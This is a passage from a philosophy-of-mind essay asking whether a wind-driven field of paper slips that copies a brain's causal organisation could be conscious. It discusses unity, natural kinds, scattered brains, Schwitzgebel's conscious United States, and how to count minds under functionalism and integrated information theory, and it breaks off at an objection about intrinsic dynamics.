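Rosa Cao, a philosopher who works on neuroscience, questions whether a neuron could have a perfect functional substitute. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), she argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do a great deal. The replacement stories treat a neuron as something that receives and sends pulses. A real neuron also responds to hormones and to chemicals in the surrounding fluid, and it grows and withdraws its connections. Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and alters cells to which they have no connection. A part that did all of this at the right speed, in the space available, might have to be very like a neuron. If so, the surgeons in these stories could not make a perfect substitute out of something very different.

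Functionalists can answer that a copy needs only the effects that matter to thinking and feeling. People stay conscious when they run fevers, drink coffee or lose brain cells, so much of the detail must be unnecessary, but nobody knows which parts. If the surgeons leave out the nitric oxide, a critic can say that experience needed it, and if they leave out nothing, the replacement may itself be a neuron.

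Cao's point is a stronger objection to the series than to the field. In a finished field, patches of slips could stand for the amount of nitric oxide around each cell, and their strings could adjust the neighbouring slips accordingly, because everything that has to respond to the gas also consists of slips. But a living neuron needs actual nitric oxide and can't respond to a slip that stands for it. So the mixed brains in the middle of the series may be impossible to build, and the arguments about fading and dancing depend on them. Chalmers could reply that mixed brains are at least logically possible, but his conclusion is about the laws of nature in our world, and stories about brains that those laws forbid are poor evidence for it.

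Some functionalists would willingly give up the series. The blog post *China brain* describes the view of Gualtiero Piccinini, who ties the functional roles of mental states to the specific mechanisms that carry them out in the brain. As the post points out, this view does not automatically imply that a nation exchanging radio messages has what consciousness requires. It need not imply that the field has it either. Piccinini's view avoids both implications by giving up the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which is the claim the field thought experiment was designed to test.

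The series of replacements therefore doesn't prove that the field is conscious, but it does make a bare appeal to absurdity look inadequate. Someone who gave the field a 5 per cent chance of being conscious from intuition alone has some reason to raise the figure, because intuition is unreliable about things so large and slow, and because there is a respectable argument on the other side, though two of its steps are doubtful. A critic who wants to keep the figure low should say what is lost between the brain and the field. If he thinks experience needs the chemistry of neurons, he can say that it starts to disappear as soon as the surgeons start work. If he has no view about chemistry, he must find some other property that the brain has and the field lacks. There are many candidates, because the series holds causal organisation fixed and lets almost everything else change. By the end, the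 parts are scattered over an area the size of Austria, joined only by string, and they move only when the wind blows.

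## Whether the field is one thing

String is all that holds the field together, and a critic may say that this is what went missing during the replacements. A brain is one thing, while the field is a great many things lying near each other. His objection has two premises:

1. Whatever has experiences is one thing in its own right, not an aggregate.
2. The wired field is an aggregate.
3. So the wired field has no experiences.

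The first premise draws on a strong intuition that a pair of people can't itself have experiences. Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, asks what it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, to be Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War, and to be the pair of them. The last question hardly makes sense. If two people pinch their arms, there are two pains, and nobody supposes that the pair feels a third. The same holds for larger groups, since it is absurd to imagine everyone on earth in agony while the collection of them is in bliss. The intuition doesn't depend on the members being people, because a pair of carrots or a pair of neurons seems just as incapable of feeling anything.

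Barnett thinks our ordinary idea of a conscious being is the idea of something with no parts, and that this also explains the intuitions about Block's nation and Searle's room. He does not claim that conscious beings have no parts, and the critic shouldn't either, because a brain has billions of them. Barnett suggests that we overlook these parts because a body looks like a single solid thing. He argues that if we have good reason to think something with parts can be conscious, we have good reason to stop trusting all these intuitions. So a critic who thinks brains are conscious needs to identify a kind of unity that a thing with parts can have but the field lacks.

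He could mean any of several kinds of unity. One is spatial cohesion, which a brick has and a pair of shoes at opposite ends of a house lacks. Another is being a natural kind, as gold is and the things on somebody's desk are not. A third is causal integration, which a running watch has because its parts affect one another, as they hardly do when loose in a bag. A fourth is the unity of experience. Someone who hears a dog bark while looking at a red door experiences the sound and the colour together, which nobody does if one person hears the bark and another sees the door.

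A thing can have some of these four kinds of unity without the others. A lump of gold is cohesive and belongs to a natural kind, but what happens in one half has little effect on the other. A telephone network is closely integrated but spread over a continent. Only the unity of experience is obviously connected with consciousness, so a critic who relies on one of the others has to explain why experience needs it.

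### Vines, hammocks and heaps

Aristotle gave one of the oldest accounts of what makes something a single thing. Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, explains it with the liana vines that Tarzan swings on. A living vine is a substance, because its tendencies to sink roots, draw up water and climb towards the light come from within it. A hammock that Tarzan ties from living vines is an artefact. He has to keep retying and pruning them, because the purpose of being a bed comes from him, not from the vines. If he forgets the hammock and the vines die and fall in a tangle, the tangle is an aggregate. It may happen to hold back water, but it isn't a dam, because nobody made it to be one.

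On this account the wired field is an artefact, since somebody built it to copy a brain. The chance field is more like the tangle, because it goes through a brain's states by chance, just as the tangle holds back water by chance. But calling the wired field an artefact doesn't answer the objection, because Aristotelians don't count artefacts as true substances either. Paper has no natural tendency to behave like a neuron, just as vines have no natural tendency to be beds. The critic can change his second premise to "the wired field is an artefact or an aggregate".

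Feser adds that a substance has powers which are more than the sum of its parts' powers. The field copies what each neuron does to its neighbours. If a living brain has further powers that affect which neurons fire, slips that follow the neuron-by-neuron rules will eventually stop matching the brain. That would mean the field was never a proper copy, but it would also be a startling discovery about brains, and nobody has made it. If the further powers don't affect the firing, they make no difference to anything the person says or does, including his complaints of pain. An Aristotelian can still maintain that feeling is one of these powers, but he then needs some reason for thinking that substances have it and artefacts don't. Being a substance isn't enough, because Feser himself says that a vine, which is a substance, has no mental life.

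In letters to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, Leibniz argued that there cannot be many things unless there are single things that make them up, and that an aggregate owes its unity to a mind that groups its members. According to *Leibniz on the Oneness of Substance* (2015), when he called a substance "one", he meant that it is a unity in itself more than that there is one of it. The Leibniz scholar Hartz uses the example of a sand dune. The wind keeps carrying off grains and bringing others, but we still call it the same dune, and its singleness seems to lie only in our minds. If so, a dune can't be in pain, because the pain would have an owner only as long as somebody grouped the grains.

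Leibniz would have denied that tying the grains together makes them one thing. He imagined a chain whose links neither touch nor interlock, but which nobody can pull apart without knowing the trick. He thought it absurd that whether the chain is one thing should depend on the cleverness of whoever next tries to separate it. In his view, parts can hold together more or less firmly, but no degree of firmness makes them one thing.

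This argument, however, counts against a brain as much as against a dune. Leibniz accepted that, and concluded that perception belongs to something without parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* points out that if his case against thinking machines succeeds, it also shows that our own minds are immaterial. Anyone who thinks that brains feel pain therefore cannot accept his conclusion about machines and reject the one about minds. In *The Correspondence between Leibniz and Arnauld*, Arnauld objected more simply, in March 1687, that other philosophers had not accepted "that which has a true unity" as a definition of substance and were free to use a different one.

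The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen accepts that some things with parts are real unities. In *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), he asks what someone would have to do to several objects to make them compose a further object. He argues that bringing them into contact isn't enough, since two people shaking hands don't create a new object that ceases to exist when they let go. He also considers fastening. Two touching objects are fastened if, of the many ways of pushing and pulling them, only a few would separate them without damage, as with a nut on a bolt. The wired field would pass this test because of its knots. But handcuffs also fasten people together, and it is hard to believe that handcuffing two people creates a new object.

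He left the question open in that paper, but in his book *Material Beings* (1990) he answered that several objects compose something only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, a cat's cells compose a cat, but a ship's planks compose nothing, so strictly speaking there are only planks arranged as a ship. The slips and strings also compose nothing, so there is no field to be in pain. He also argued that things can do many jobs together without composing anything, but can think together only if they compose a thinker.

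That is an independent reason for the first premise, but it implies only that where there is thinking there is a thinker. It doesn't explain why only a life could supply one, as the critic needs it to. On this view, a brain inside a head isn't one thing either, because it is an organ and not an organism, and the real unity is the animal. Hershenov defends this position, arguing that an animal has an independence and a genuine boundary that a brain-sized thinker would lack, and that a shared life explains why the animal's parts belong together.

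If they are right, the critic should compare the field with a whole animal. An animal feeds, grows and repairs itself, whereas the field needs its builder to patch torn slips. But these processes continue in a patient under deep anaesthesia, who feels nothing. So in our own case, life doesn't make the difference between being conscious and unconscious. Life could still be necessary for consciousness, as a blood supply is, but anyone who claims this has to explain what life contributes.

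### What sort of thing it is

The critic may really be objecting that "field of paper slips" doesn't name a natural kind. On one account, the members of a natural kind share an underlying nature that explains their other features. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, which explains why gold is dense, yellow and slow to react. No such nature explains what the field does. The slips could have been made of tin, and the builder could have tied the strings differently.

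Brains have no defining feature comparable to gold's 79 protons, though. Neurons vary greatly in shape and chemistry. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, so most of what their brains have in common evolved separately. Many philosophers of biology doubt that even a species has an essence. An account strict enough to exclude the field on these grounds would probably exclude the brain as well.

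Richard Boyd developed a looser account with biology in mind. For him, a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, with no single property being necessary. Tigers tend to have stripes, big teeth and a taste for meat because they interbreed and develop in similar ways, but an albino tiger with no teeth is still a tiger. Vertebrate brains fit this account well. They share types of cell, chemical messengers and a general layout because they share ancestors and the genes that control growth. The field is a poor fit because it is a one-off, and studying it would reveal little about other unusual things.

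The field could have a better claim to belong to a real kind if other builders copied its design because it worked. Catches, strings and slips would then regularly occur together because of the copying, and Crawford Elder has argued that some artefacts do form real kinds this way. But surely the first field wouldn't begin to feel pain when the hundredth was built. Whether something belongs to a kind, in Boyd's sense, can depend on what else exists and how it came about, and it would be strange if whether something feels pain depended on those things too. Donald Davidson's Swampman raises the same doubt. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a man. The duplicate has no parents and no evolutionary history, so he may not belong to the human species, but most people would think he might feel pain.

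Functionalists can also say that the field and the brain belong to the same natural kind, whose members share this causal organisation. Jaegwon Kim argued against treating such groupings as kinds, using the example of jade. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on one don't justify conclusions about the other. He thought that if pain could occur in neurons, silicon and paper, "pain" would be like "jade", and there would be no general science of pain.

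The comparison somewhat understates how alike the field and the brain are. The two minerals share a few superficial features, whereas the field and the brain match in every respect that concerns which states lead to which. If distraction dulls the dreamer's toothache, the corresponding change among the slips weakens the pattern that corresponds to toothache. Psychological generalisations of that sort carry over from the brain to the field, although chemical ones don't. But a critic can grant that the two belong to a good scientific kind and still ask whether all its members feel anything, so the question of kinds doesn't help either side much.

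### Taking a brain apart

Blackmon (2010) points out in *Minds and Material Composition* that a brain is itself a scattered object, because like everything made of molecules it consists of particles with gaps between them. He imagines moving one neuron a few inches outside the head. Circuits link it to its old neighbours and deliver the same signals at the same times, so it behaves as before. It would do so even from miles away, because signals travel far faster in optical fibre than in nerves. Where a neuron would have released chemicals onto its neighbour, a device at the far end of the circuit releases the same chemicals from a store.

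Moving one cell would surely not end anyone's experience, but Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) imagines a brain being separated further and further. A dying man's friends keep his brain in a bath and feed it pleasant experiences until a tipsy watchman accidentally splits it in two. The friends consider joining the halves by wire and then by radio, but reject both because the signals would arrive slightly late. Instead, they use programmed cartridges to give each half the impulses it would have received from the other. A worrier called Cassander protests that they are discarding one normal condition of experience after another, first the closeness of the halves and then the causal connection between them. The friends always reply that the change would make no difference to the neurons. After ten centuries, every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, and none of them affects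 any other.

Zuboff's finished brain therefore resembles the chance field. Testing the critic's first premise requires a brain whose scattered neurons still exchange signals, and Peter Unger described one in 1990. In Barnett's summary, surgeons halve the brain, then halve the halves, and fit radio transceivers at every cut, until each neuron sits in its own container miles from the rest. Radio is so much faster than normal signalling between neurons that the timing is preserved. The body, also connected by radio, behaves as before, and if somebody holds a rose under its nose, it says that the rose smells lovely.

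Unger thought that the neurons were conscious before the separation but not after it. No exact distance marks the change, so he inferred that it can be vague whether something is conscious. But if experience faded as the containers moved apart, the man would go on praising roses he could no longer smell, just as Joe would go on describing a red he could no longer see. Here the critic can't attribute the fading to silicon, because every cell is living human tissue.

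If the man still smells the rose, a conscious being needs neither spatial cohesion nor the unity of a living organism. Each neuron is alive in its own bath, but the neurons no longer share a life in van Inwagen's sense. A critic might use Barnett's distinction to reply that the scattered neurons could *support* a conscious subject without *being* one. If so, the functionalist can say the same about the slips. The objection would show at most that whoever feels the pain is not identical with a collection of paper and string, and functionalism would still imply that somebody feels it.

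But the functionalist shouldn't defend the spread brain on the ground that no neuron can register how far away its neighbours are. A neuron can't register where its impulses come from either, and Zuboff's engineers use the same reasoning to dispense with causal connection. In the end one of them realises that if neither closeness nor connection matters, the neurons firing in any attendant's head would produce the experience as well as those in the baths. Every possible experience would then be going on everywhere, and nobody could trust the experiences that had taught him about neurons. A better defence is that distance makes no difference to a brain's causal organisation, while cutting the connections destroys it.

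Blackmon asks why the connections should matter when distance doesn't. He separates a *pattern* of activation, meaning which neurons fire and when, from a *spread* of activation, in which neurons set one another off. A master computer that takes no input could make isolated neurons fire in the right pattern, like the bulbs on a theatre sign. Suppose that experience requires spread, and that the computer cuts its signals just as the neurons regain their connections. The person would then suddenly wake up even though every neuron does only what it would have done anyway, which looks like magic to Blackmon.

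It looks less like magic if experience belongs to the whole and not to any one neuron. Suppose two people on the telephone are each listening to a recording that happens to fit what they say. Neither can tell, and each says exactly what they would have said to the other, but they aren't having a conversation, because nothing passes between them. Blackmon ends by suggesting, along these lines, that a mind may consist of the neurons together with whatever carries the signals between them, or even of the signals alone. In the wired field, the strings and the pulls along them would then be part of the mind. They also give the field a unity that the dune lacks, since whether a string pulls on a catch doesn't depend on how anybody groups the slips.

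### The United States

Causal integration may be all the unity that consciousness requires, in which case things made of separate pieces might be unified enough to be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, coins the word "contiguism" for our prejudice against such things. He imagines "supersquids" near the star Sirius that are as intelligent as we are and whose brains lie mainly in their thousand tentacles. The tentacles exchange signals by light, so a supersquid can detach them and send them across the sea without interrupting its thinking. He also imagines visitors from Antares who look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. A materialist who denied that these creatures had experiences merely because their parts were separated by gaps would seem provincial.

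Schwitzgebel then compares the United States to a brain. He estimates that a human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If even one three-hundredth of what those receptors pick up counts as information from other people, the country has about 10¹⁴ links too. It also feeds itself, responds to attacks, counts its own members and announces its opinions to other countries. He argues that, by the standards materialists usually apply, it is at least as good a candidate for consciousness as a rabbit, which most materialists think is conscious.

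The figures are less impressive than they look, because seeing a stranger's coat is not much like receiving a signal at a synapse. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, so he relies on the country's goals and self-monitoring. He is unsure whether his argument shows that the United States is conscious, that materialists need better criteria, or that nobody should put much trust in general theories of mind.

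Schwitzgebel's critics mostly rely on the fact that the United States is made up of people. Chalmers suggested to him, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mainly from those of its individual citizens and only slightly from the relations between them. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, which makes them conventional, like the numbers on a thermometer. Kammerer (2015) argues in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* that a materialist can consistently reject Schwitzgebel's conclusion. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle seems ad hoc, may not exclude all actual groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend on seemingly irrelevant details inside its members.

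Whoever wins that argument, the field is a better candidate for consciousness than the United States. A slip of paper has almost no abilities, so whatever the field can do comes from the relations between its slips. No slip has conscious states on which the others could depend. Dretske could still object that the slips get their meaning, if any, from a builder outside the field, but that objection concerns interpretation, not unity. The field also copies a brain's organisation in detail, whereas the United States at best shares some of its general features. A mainstream functionalist can therefore deny that the United States is conscious, but can't use the same reasons against the field.

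### Experiences that belong together

So the wired field has as much causal integration as a brain. It lacks the unity of a living thing, and it belongs to no natural kind except perhaps a functional one. The best independent reason to think that a conscious being needs a special unity comes from the unity of experience. A subject who has experiences A, B and C at one moment has A-with-B-with-C. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) includes this unity among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, but he argues that nobody can tell by introspection or by analysing concepts whether it is essential. Suppose it is. An observer doesn't decide whether a sound and a colour occur together in someone's experience, so whatever has both must be more than a collection that an observer has chosen to treat as one.

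William James made a related point in 1890. If twelve men each think as hard as they can of one word of a sentence, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together. Rosenberg (2012), in *Causality and the Combination Problem*, replies that standing close together is the wrong relation. Pushing eight glasses of water together doesn't form a puddle, but waves that meet can form a single wave, and cells that interact in a fetus form an organ. Unlike James's men, who keep their words to themselves, the slips in the wired field pull on one another.

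This argument counts against the mapped field, and perhaps against the chance field, but it gives no reason to require a life or a natural kind. Some evidence even points the other way. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, many patients could not say whether a picture shown to one half matched a picture shown to the other. They were still living human beings, and their brains were still in one piece. Researchers disagree about whether such patients' experience divides, but if it does, it divides because signals no longer cross between the halves, which is a loss of causal integration.

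Causal integration is hard to use as a test for being one thing because it comes in degrees and has no obvious edges. Every slip in the field can affect every other through enough strings, but the slips in any small patch also affect one another, and radio links may join the whole field to a distant body. Rosenberg calls this the boundary problem. Things interact at many levels of nature, and it is hard to say why there should be a subject at one level and none just above or below it. In integrated information theory, a measure of integration is meant to pick out the right level. Without a rule like this, a functionalist who says that the strings make the field one thing will find it hard to explain why each small patch isn't one thing too.

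## How many minds the field would contain

A critic who grants that the field can be conscious can still ask which collection of slips has the experiences, and how many such collections there are. Functionalism sets no limit on how many things in one place can have the right organisation.

### One slip fewer

Suppose we draw a boundary around everything in the field except one slip. That slip stays in place with its strings attached, but we count its pulls as input from outside. The other slips affect one another exactly as before, and a person who lost one neuron would still be conscious. So if the whole field is in pain, the field minus this slip seems to be in pain too, and since it is a different collection, it seems to be a second sufferer. There are 86 billion ways to leave out one slip, and nearly four billion trillion ways to leave out two.

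Metaphysicians call this the problem of the many and often illustrate it with clouds. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. The count matters much more for minds than for clouds, because it determines whether a toothache has one sufferer or billions.

Putnam's ban on conscious parts in *The Nature of Mental States* doesn't solve the problem of overlapping collections on either of two readings. He proposed it to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain. If he meant only that a sufferer can't divide into parts that *all* have the organisation needed for pain, the ban doesn't exclude collections that differ by one slip, because a single slip lacks that organisation. If he meant that no part at all may have it, the ban excludes too much. The whole field would not be conscious, because the field minus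 one slip would also have that organisation. Only collections that would lose it if any slip were removed would qualify. Likewise, your whole brain would not be conscious, though some portions just large enough to have that organisation might be.

Block calls this sort of stipulation ad hoc. If no part of a sufferer could be sentient, he points out, pregnant women and people with sentient parasites would feel no pain. He also considers a version in which a conscious part disqualifies the whole only if it plays a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation, but rejects it because of his example of tiny people who fly ships in place of particles. The charge seems fair, since Putnam gives no reason why having conscious parts should stop a thing from feeling pain, except that he wants to rule out swarms of bees.

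### Slicing the field in two

The builder can also increase the number of candidates without adding material, by dividing the existing parts. She slits each slip from its hinge to its free edge, cuts each catch and its flat steel spring down the middle, and separates each string into two strands. The left strands go to the left catches and the right strands to the right. Each strand pulls half as hard as the whole string did, but each half-spring gives way at half the force, so every half-slip still flips when *k* of its strands are taut. Each half-slip also weighs half as much and catches half the wind. She now has two complete fields in the same grass, each going through the brain's states.

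The slicing problem is a thought experiment about a computer that runs on water. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, and pressing it again slides the sheet out. The builder of the field can get the same effect by joining the halves of each slip and string with removable clips. If the field was in pain, taking off the clips seems to create a second sufferer, and putting them back seems to eliminate one. Ten rounds of slicing would produce 1,024 sufferers from the original materials.

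It is hard to say when the second mind appears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a computer whose copper wires are split lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other. He concludes that the doubling must happen when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would carry on with its own calculation if its inputs changed. Removing the clips in the field is like adding the insulation, because while the clips are on, a snag in the left half of a slip also holds back the right half.

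But the builder can take off the trillions of clips one at a time. Bostrom answers that separating a single component duplicates no experience, because a single component is too simple to have one. Once a separated stretch of circuit is large enough to support an experience by itself, and stays separate for long enough, that bit of experience occurs twice. Halfway through the job, there might be two toothaches but only one experience of the street in the dream. This is strange, but no stranger than a whole mind appearing when the last clip comes off.

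### A third mind from two copies

Most people would count two minds in the sliced field, but Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalists have to count three. His argument works just as well for two copies a thousand miles apart, so we can consider a field A and an exact duplicate, A*, that stays in step with it. We then pair each slip in A with its twin in A* and treat each pair as one part. A pair is "up" when both slips are up and "down" when both are down. If the two differ, the pair is broken and the system counts as dead.

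1. According to functionalism, anything with the organisation of a mind is a mind.
2. A and A* both have that organisation.
3. The pairs form a further system, A**, with the same organisation.
4. A** is neither A nor A*, so there are at least three minds.
5. But copying one person produces two people, not three.
6. So functionalism is false.

A functionalist might say that A** can't be a separate mind because it contains A. Pruss answers that if containment deprives A of a mind, it also deprives A* of one, which leaves one mind where there should be two. If it deprives A** of a mind instead, a person would stop having a mind when surgeons replaced one tiny part of his brain with a conscious little man who did the same job.

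The more promising reply is that A** isn't a real system. A's slips pull only on A's slips, and A*'s only on A*'s, so no pair acts as a unit. Pruss answers that functionalists shouldn't care how a part works inside, and that a pair does depend on both its members, since it breaks if they disagree. But when a pair "breaks", both fields carry on, and only the person who listed the pairs counts the result as dead.

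To meet this, Pruss adds a watcher named Black, who will blow up both copies as soon as any pair disagrees. The broken state now has real effects, though Black never has to do anything. It would be odd if he created a new mind merely by watching and planning to intervene. Since Black would be part of every pair, Pruss also considers a crowd with one watcher for each pair. If one of them dozes off, does the extra mind vanish? If not, how many must doze off before it does?

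Black makes A** less like a brain, though. A person can survive losing a neuron, whereas A** would die at the first disagreement between two slips. For convenience, Pruss treats any system as dead once one part breaks, which makes A and A** look alike. But a functionalist who counts a brain's tolerance of damage as part of its organisation can deny that A** shares that organisation. Pruss also admits that his argument covers only deterministic systems. If neurons fire partly by chance, two copied brains will soon diverge, and every pair of neurons will behave differently from a single neuron. This limitation doesn't exempt the field, because its springs and strings are deterministic.

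### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed a theory of consciousness that includes a rule for counting minds. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues present its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They start from features they think every experience must have, such as existing for the one who has it and being one whole with definite contents. They then look for corresponding features in physical things. To find out whether a collection of slips is conscious, someone applying the theory would go through roughly these steps.

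1. Hold everything outside the collection fixed in its current state, and work out how the slips inside would affect one another from every state they could be in. This gives the collection's *intrinsic cause-effect power*, its power to make a difference to itself.
2. Find the particular past and future states that the collection's present state most strongly specifies.
3. Imagine cutting the collection into parts, so that chance replaces the influence of one part on another, and work out how much of this power is lost. Do so for every possible cut. The cut that does the least damage, with an adjustment for how many connections it severs, gives the collection's *integrated information*, written φ.
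4. Compare φ for all the collections that overlap. The one with the highest φ is conscious, and the others are not conscious at all. This is the *exclusion* rule.

The mathematical paper *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) explains φ as how much a candidate "resists being cut into causally independent pieces". A separate quantity, capital Φ, measures how much consciousness the candidate with the highest φ has. Albantakis and colleagues compare candidates within a network of three units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a φ of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and a by itself has 0.06. The pair is therefore the conscious candidate, because its φ is the highest.

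Under the theory, the whole field, the field minus one slip and every small patch are all candidate minds, but at most one of any overlapping set can be a mind. After the field is sliced in two, the halves taken together score zero because a cut between them severs no connections, so there can be two minds but not a third made of both halves. A** fails for the same reason.

φ depends on which slips affect which, and on whether the influence runs in both directions. Two slips, A and B, that each flip when one string pulls could be connected in a loop, so that A pulls on B and B pulls on A. They could also be connected one way, so that a string from outside pulls on A every other step, and A pulls on B. Both pairs flip in the same sequence: A, B, A, B.

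| | Loop | One-way pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance replaces A's pull on B | B's next move becomes a guess | B's next move becomes a guess |
| Chance replaces B's pull on A | A's next move becomes a guess | Nothing changes |
| Damage from the mildest cut | Some | None |
| Integrated information | Above zero | Zero |

In a comment on the neuroscientist Romain Brette's blog post *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Albantakis applies this to a simple light sensor that is on in the light and off in the dark. She says the sensor has a Φ of zero because its current state can't affect its next state.

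The wired field has all the loops of the brain it copies, and the theory doesn't require living cells. So the theory could count the field as conscious, provided that no smaller or larger collection had a higher φ. But this doesn't mean that running the brain's computation is enough. Suppose the builder lays out 1,000 fields in a row, one for each step in a second of thought. A string that ran from slip A to slip B in the single field now runs from slip A in each field to slip B in the next, and extra slips pass along the positions of the sliding knots. She sets the slips in the first field to match the dreaming brain. Each field in turn takes on the state that the single wired field would have reached at that step, as it would have from any starting state.

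The row seems to run the same computation as the wired field, but all its strings run forwards, so its φ is zero. A functionalist might object that a thousand different slips now stand for one neuron. But as Pruss mentions in a different context, ordinary computers often move data from one place in memory to another, and nobody thinks this changes the computation. If the theory is right, the single field could be conscious even though the row is not, which contradicts computational functionalism.

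Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects to the exclusion rule because having the *most* of something depends on what else is around. Under this rule, a conscious field would lose its consciousness if somebody tied it into a larger network with a higher φ, even if all its slips went on flipping as before. That is awkward for a theory that starts from the claim that experience exists for itself. The argument for the rule also seems to have a gap. My experience is definite in that it includes the room in front of me and not the one next door, but that doesn't rule out a slightly smaller part of my brain having a definite experience of its own.

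In *Integrated Information Theory*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a different objection, that "not every expander is a brain". An expander is a network that is hard to cut into separate pieces, and a large one can have a great deal of integrated information without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. So a builder who wanted a conscious field might do better to tie the strings into a network that is as hard as possible to separate than to copy a brain.

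### Alice, Bob and the monitor

Pruss (2024) has since made a counting argument against both theories, which starts with a conscious electronic system named Alice and an exact copy, Bob, who receives the same inputs. A monitor checks each of Alice's components against Bob's and will reset them all to zero if any two disagree. They never disagree, so the monitor never acts and should make no difference to either mind, but Pruss thinks both theories imply that it does.

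He argues that if functionalism is true, Alice may no longer have a mind. With the monitor in place, her components can't produce any result that differs from Bob's, so they no longer have the functions that made her conscious. A functionalist can answer that a glass packed in foam is still fragile. The foam interferes with what the glass would otherwise do, and the monitor does the same to Alice.

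Pruss argues that integrated information theory implies too many minds. Alice and Bob together have a very low Φ, because each depends on the other for only about one bit of information, which is whether they agree. But Pruss claims that any mixture of some of Alice's components with Bob's counterparts of the rest behaves just as Alice does and so has the same Φ as she does. With *n* components there are 2ⁿ mixtures, counting Alice and Bob themselves, so the monitor would have created 2ⁿ − 2 new minds. If *n* is a hundred billion, their interests would far outweigh everybody else's.

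This works only if the monitor is a kind of law that governs Alice and Bob, rather than a mechanism with parts of its own. Suppose Alice and Bob are two wired fields. The builder can make a monitor by giving each pair of twins the "one or the other but not both" circuit and running a string from each circuit to a device that resets everything. A mixture of Alice's northern half and Bob's southern half then has a φ of zero, because the two halves have no effect on each other when the monitor and everything else outside the mixture are held fixed. Alice's northern slips pull on her own southern slips, which are not in the mixture. Including the monitor would connect the halves only through a signal that some twins had disagreed, which Pruss himself treats as too little to matter. Even if the mixtures did tie, the procedure that Albantakis and colleagues describe always produces systems that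 don't overlap, so the mixtures could not all be conscious.

### What functionalists can say about counting

Functionalists could get a sensible number without adopting integrated information theory if they counted minds by causal independence, as Bostrom's treatment of the copper wire suggests. Two systems support two minds if they would diverge when given different inputs. Separate copies pass this test, and so do the halves of a sliced field. A** adds nothing to the count, since it can't diverge from A and A*. The field and the field minus one slip can hardly diverge either, so they count as one.

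The monitor makes this rule harder to apply, because Alice and Bob can't diverge while it is switched on. A functionalist may reply that we should ask what they would do without it. But the two halves of a clipped field would also diverge without the clips, and like the monitor, the clips do nothing as long as the halves agree. The best answer is probably that a clip would bring the halves back into agreement and let a single calculation continue, whereas the monitor would stop two calculations. That is a real difference in causal organisation, but a small one for a person's existence to depend on.

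A second option is to count types of experience, not occurrences of each type. Slicing the field then leaves the count unchanged, because the same experience has two physical bases. Arnold Zuboff has defended a view of this kind. Bostrom argues that it has intolerable consequences. If a brain somewhere is already in agony, making an exact copy would do no further harm. And if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so nobody could cause any pain. The view also makes minds too easy to create. If a visitor to the sliced field held down a single slip in the left half, the halves would diverge and one sufferer would become two.

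Finally, functionalists can deny that there has to be an exact number of minds. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* raises the possibility that some actual minds on earth can't be counted in whole numbers, although a report of "two and three-quarters" people in a conference room would sound like a joke. If each clip in the field works only some of the time, the field changes smoothly from one computer into two as the clips become less reliable, and any point chosen for the second mind's appearance would be arbitrary. Bostrom suggests that there might be 1.78 experiences of the same kind. Even without any copying, a computer with unreliable parts that happens to run correctly might support 0.85 of a mind. If the experience were a pain, the fraction would measure how much of it there was, not how intense it felt.

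Pruss objects that the extra mind can't be vague, because if it exists, it is thinking clearly about whatever the original is thinking about, such as general relativity. But the thinking could be clear even if it were unclear whether to count one mind or two. Similarly, when a river divides around a string of islands, we may not know whether to call it one river or two, however deep the water is.

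Brains raise some of these questions too. Your brain minus one neuron is as good a candidate for a mind as the field minus one slip, and so is your brain minus any other neuron. However, nobody can slit living neurons down the middle and keep them working, and noise would soon make two copied brains diverge. The forum post *Mind is uncountable* raises the possibility that the dorsal visual stream, the part of the visual system that handles space, might have small experiences of its own. This would be hard to check, because that stream is cut off from the thoughts and memories that a person can report. Introspection can't settle the overlapping cases either, because if billions of subjects shared your brain, each would be sure that it was the only one, and they would all make the same spoken reports.

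You know there is at least one subject in your head, even if you can't prove there is *only* one. So we can't conclude that a brain or the field contains no minds just because we have no agreed way to count them.

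## Whether being driven by the wind matters

However many minds the field might contain, nothing happens in any of them on a still day. The person whose brain it copies goes on dreaming in a dark, quiet bedroom where nothing disturbs her. A critic may therefore object that the brain's activity is its own, whereas the field moves only when the wind moves it:

1. A conscious system has intrinsic dynamics, meaning activity that it generates and regulates itself.
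2. The wired field does not generate or regulate its own activity, because the wind drives it.
3. So the wired field is not conscious.

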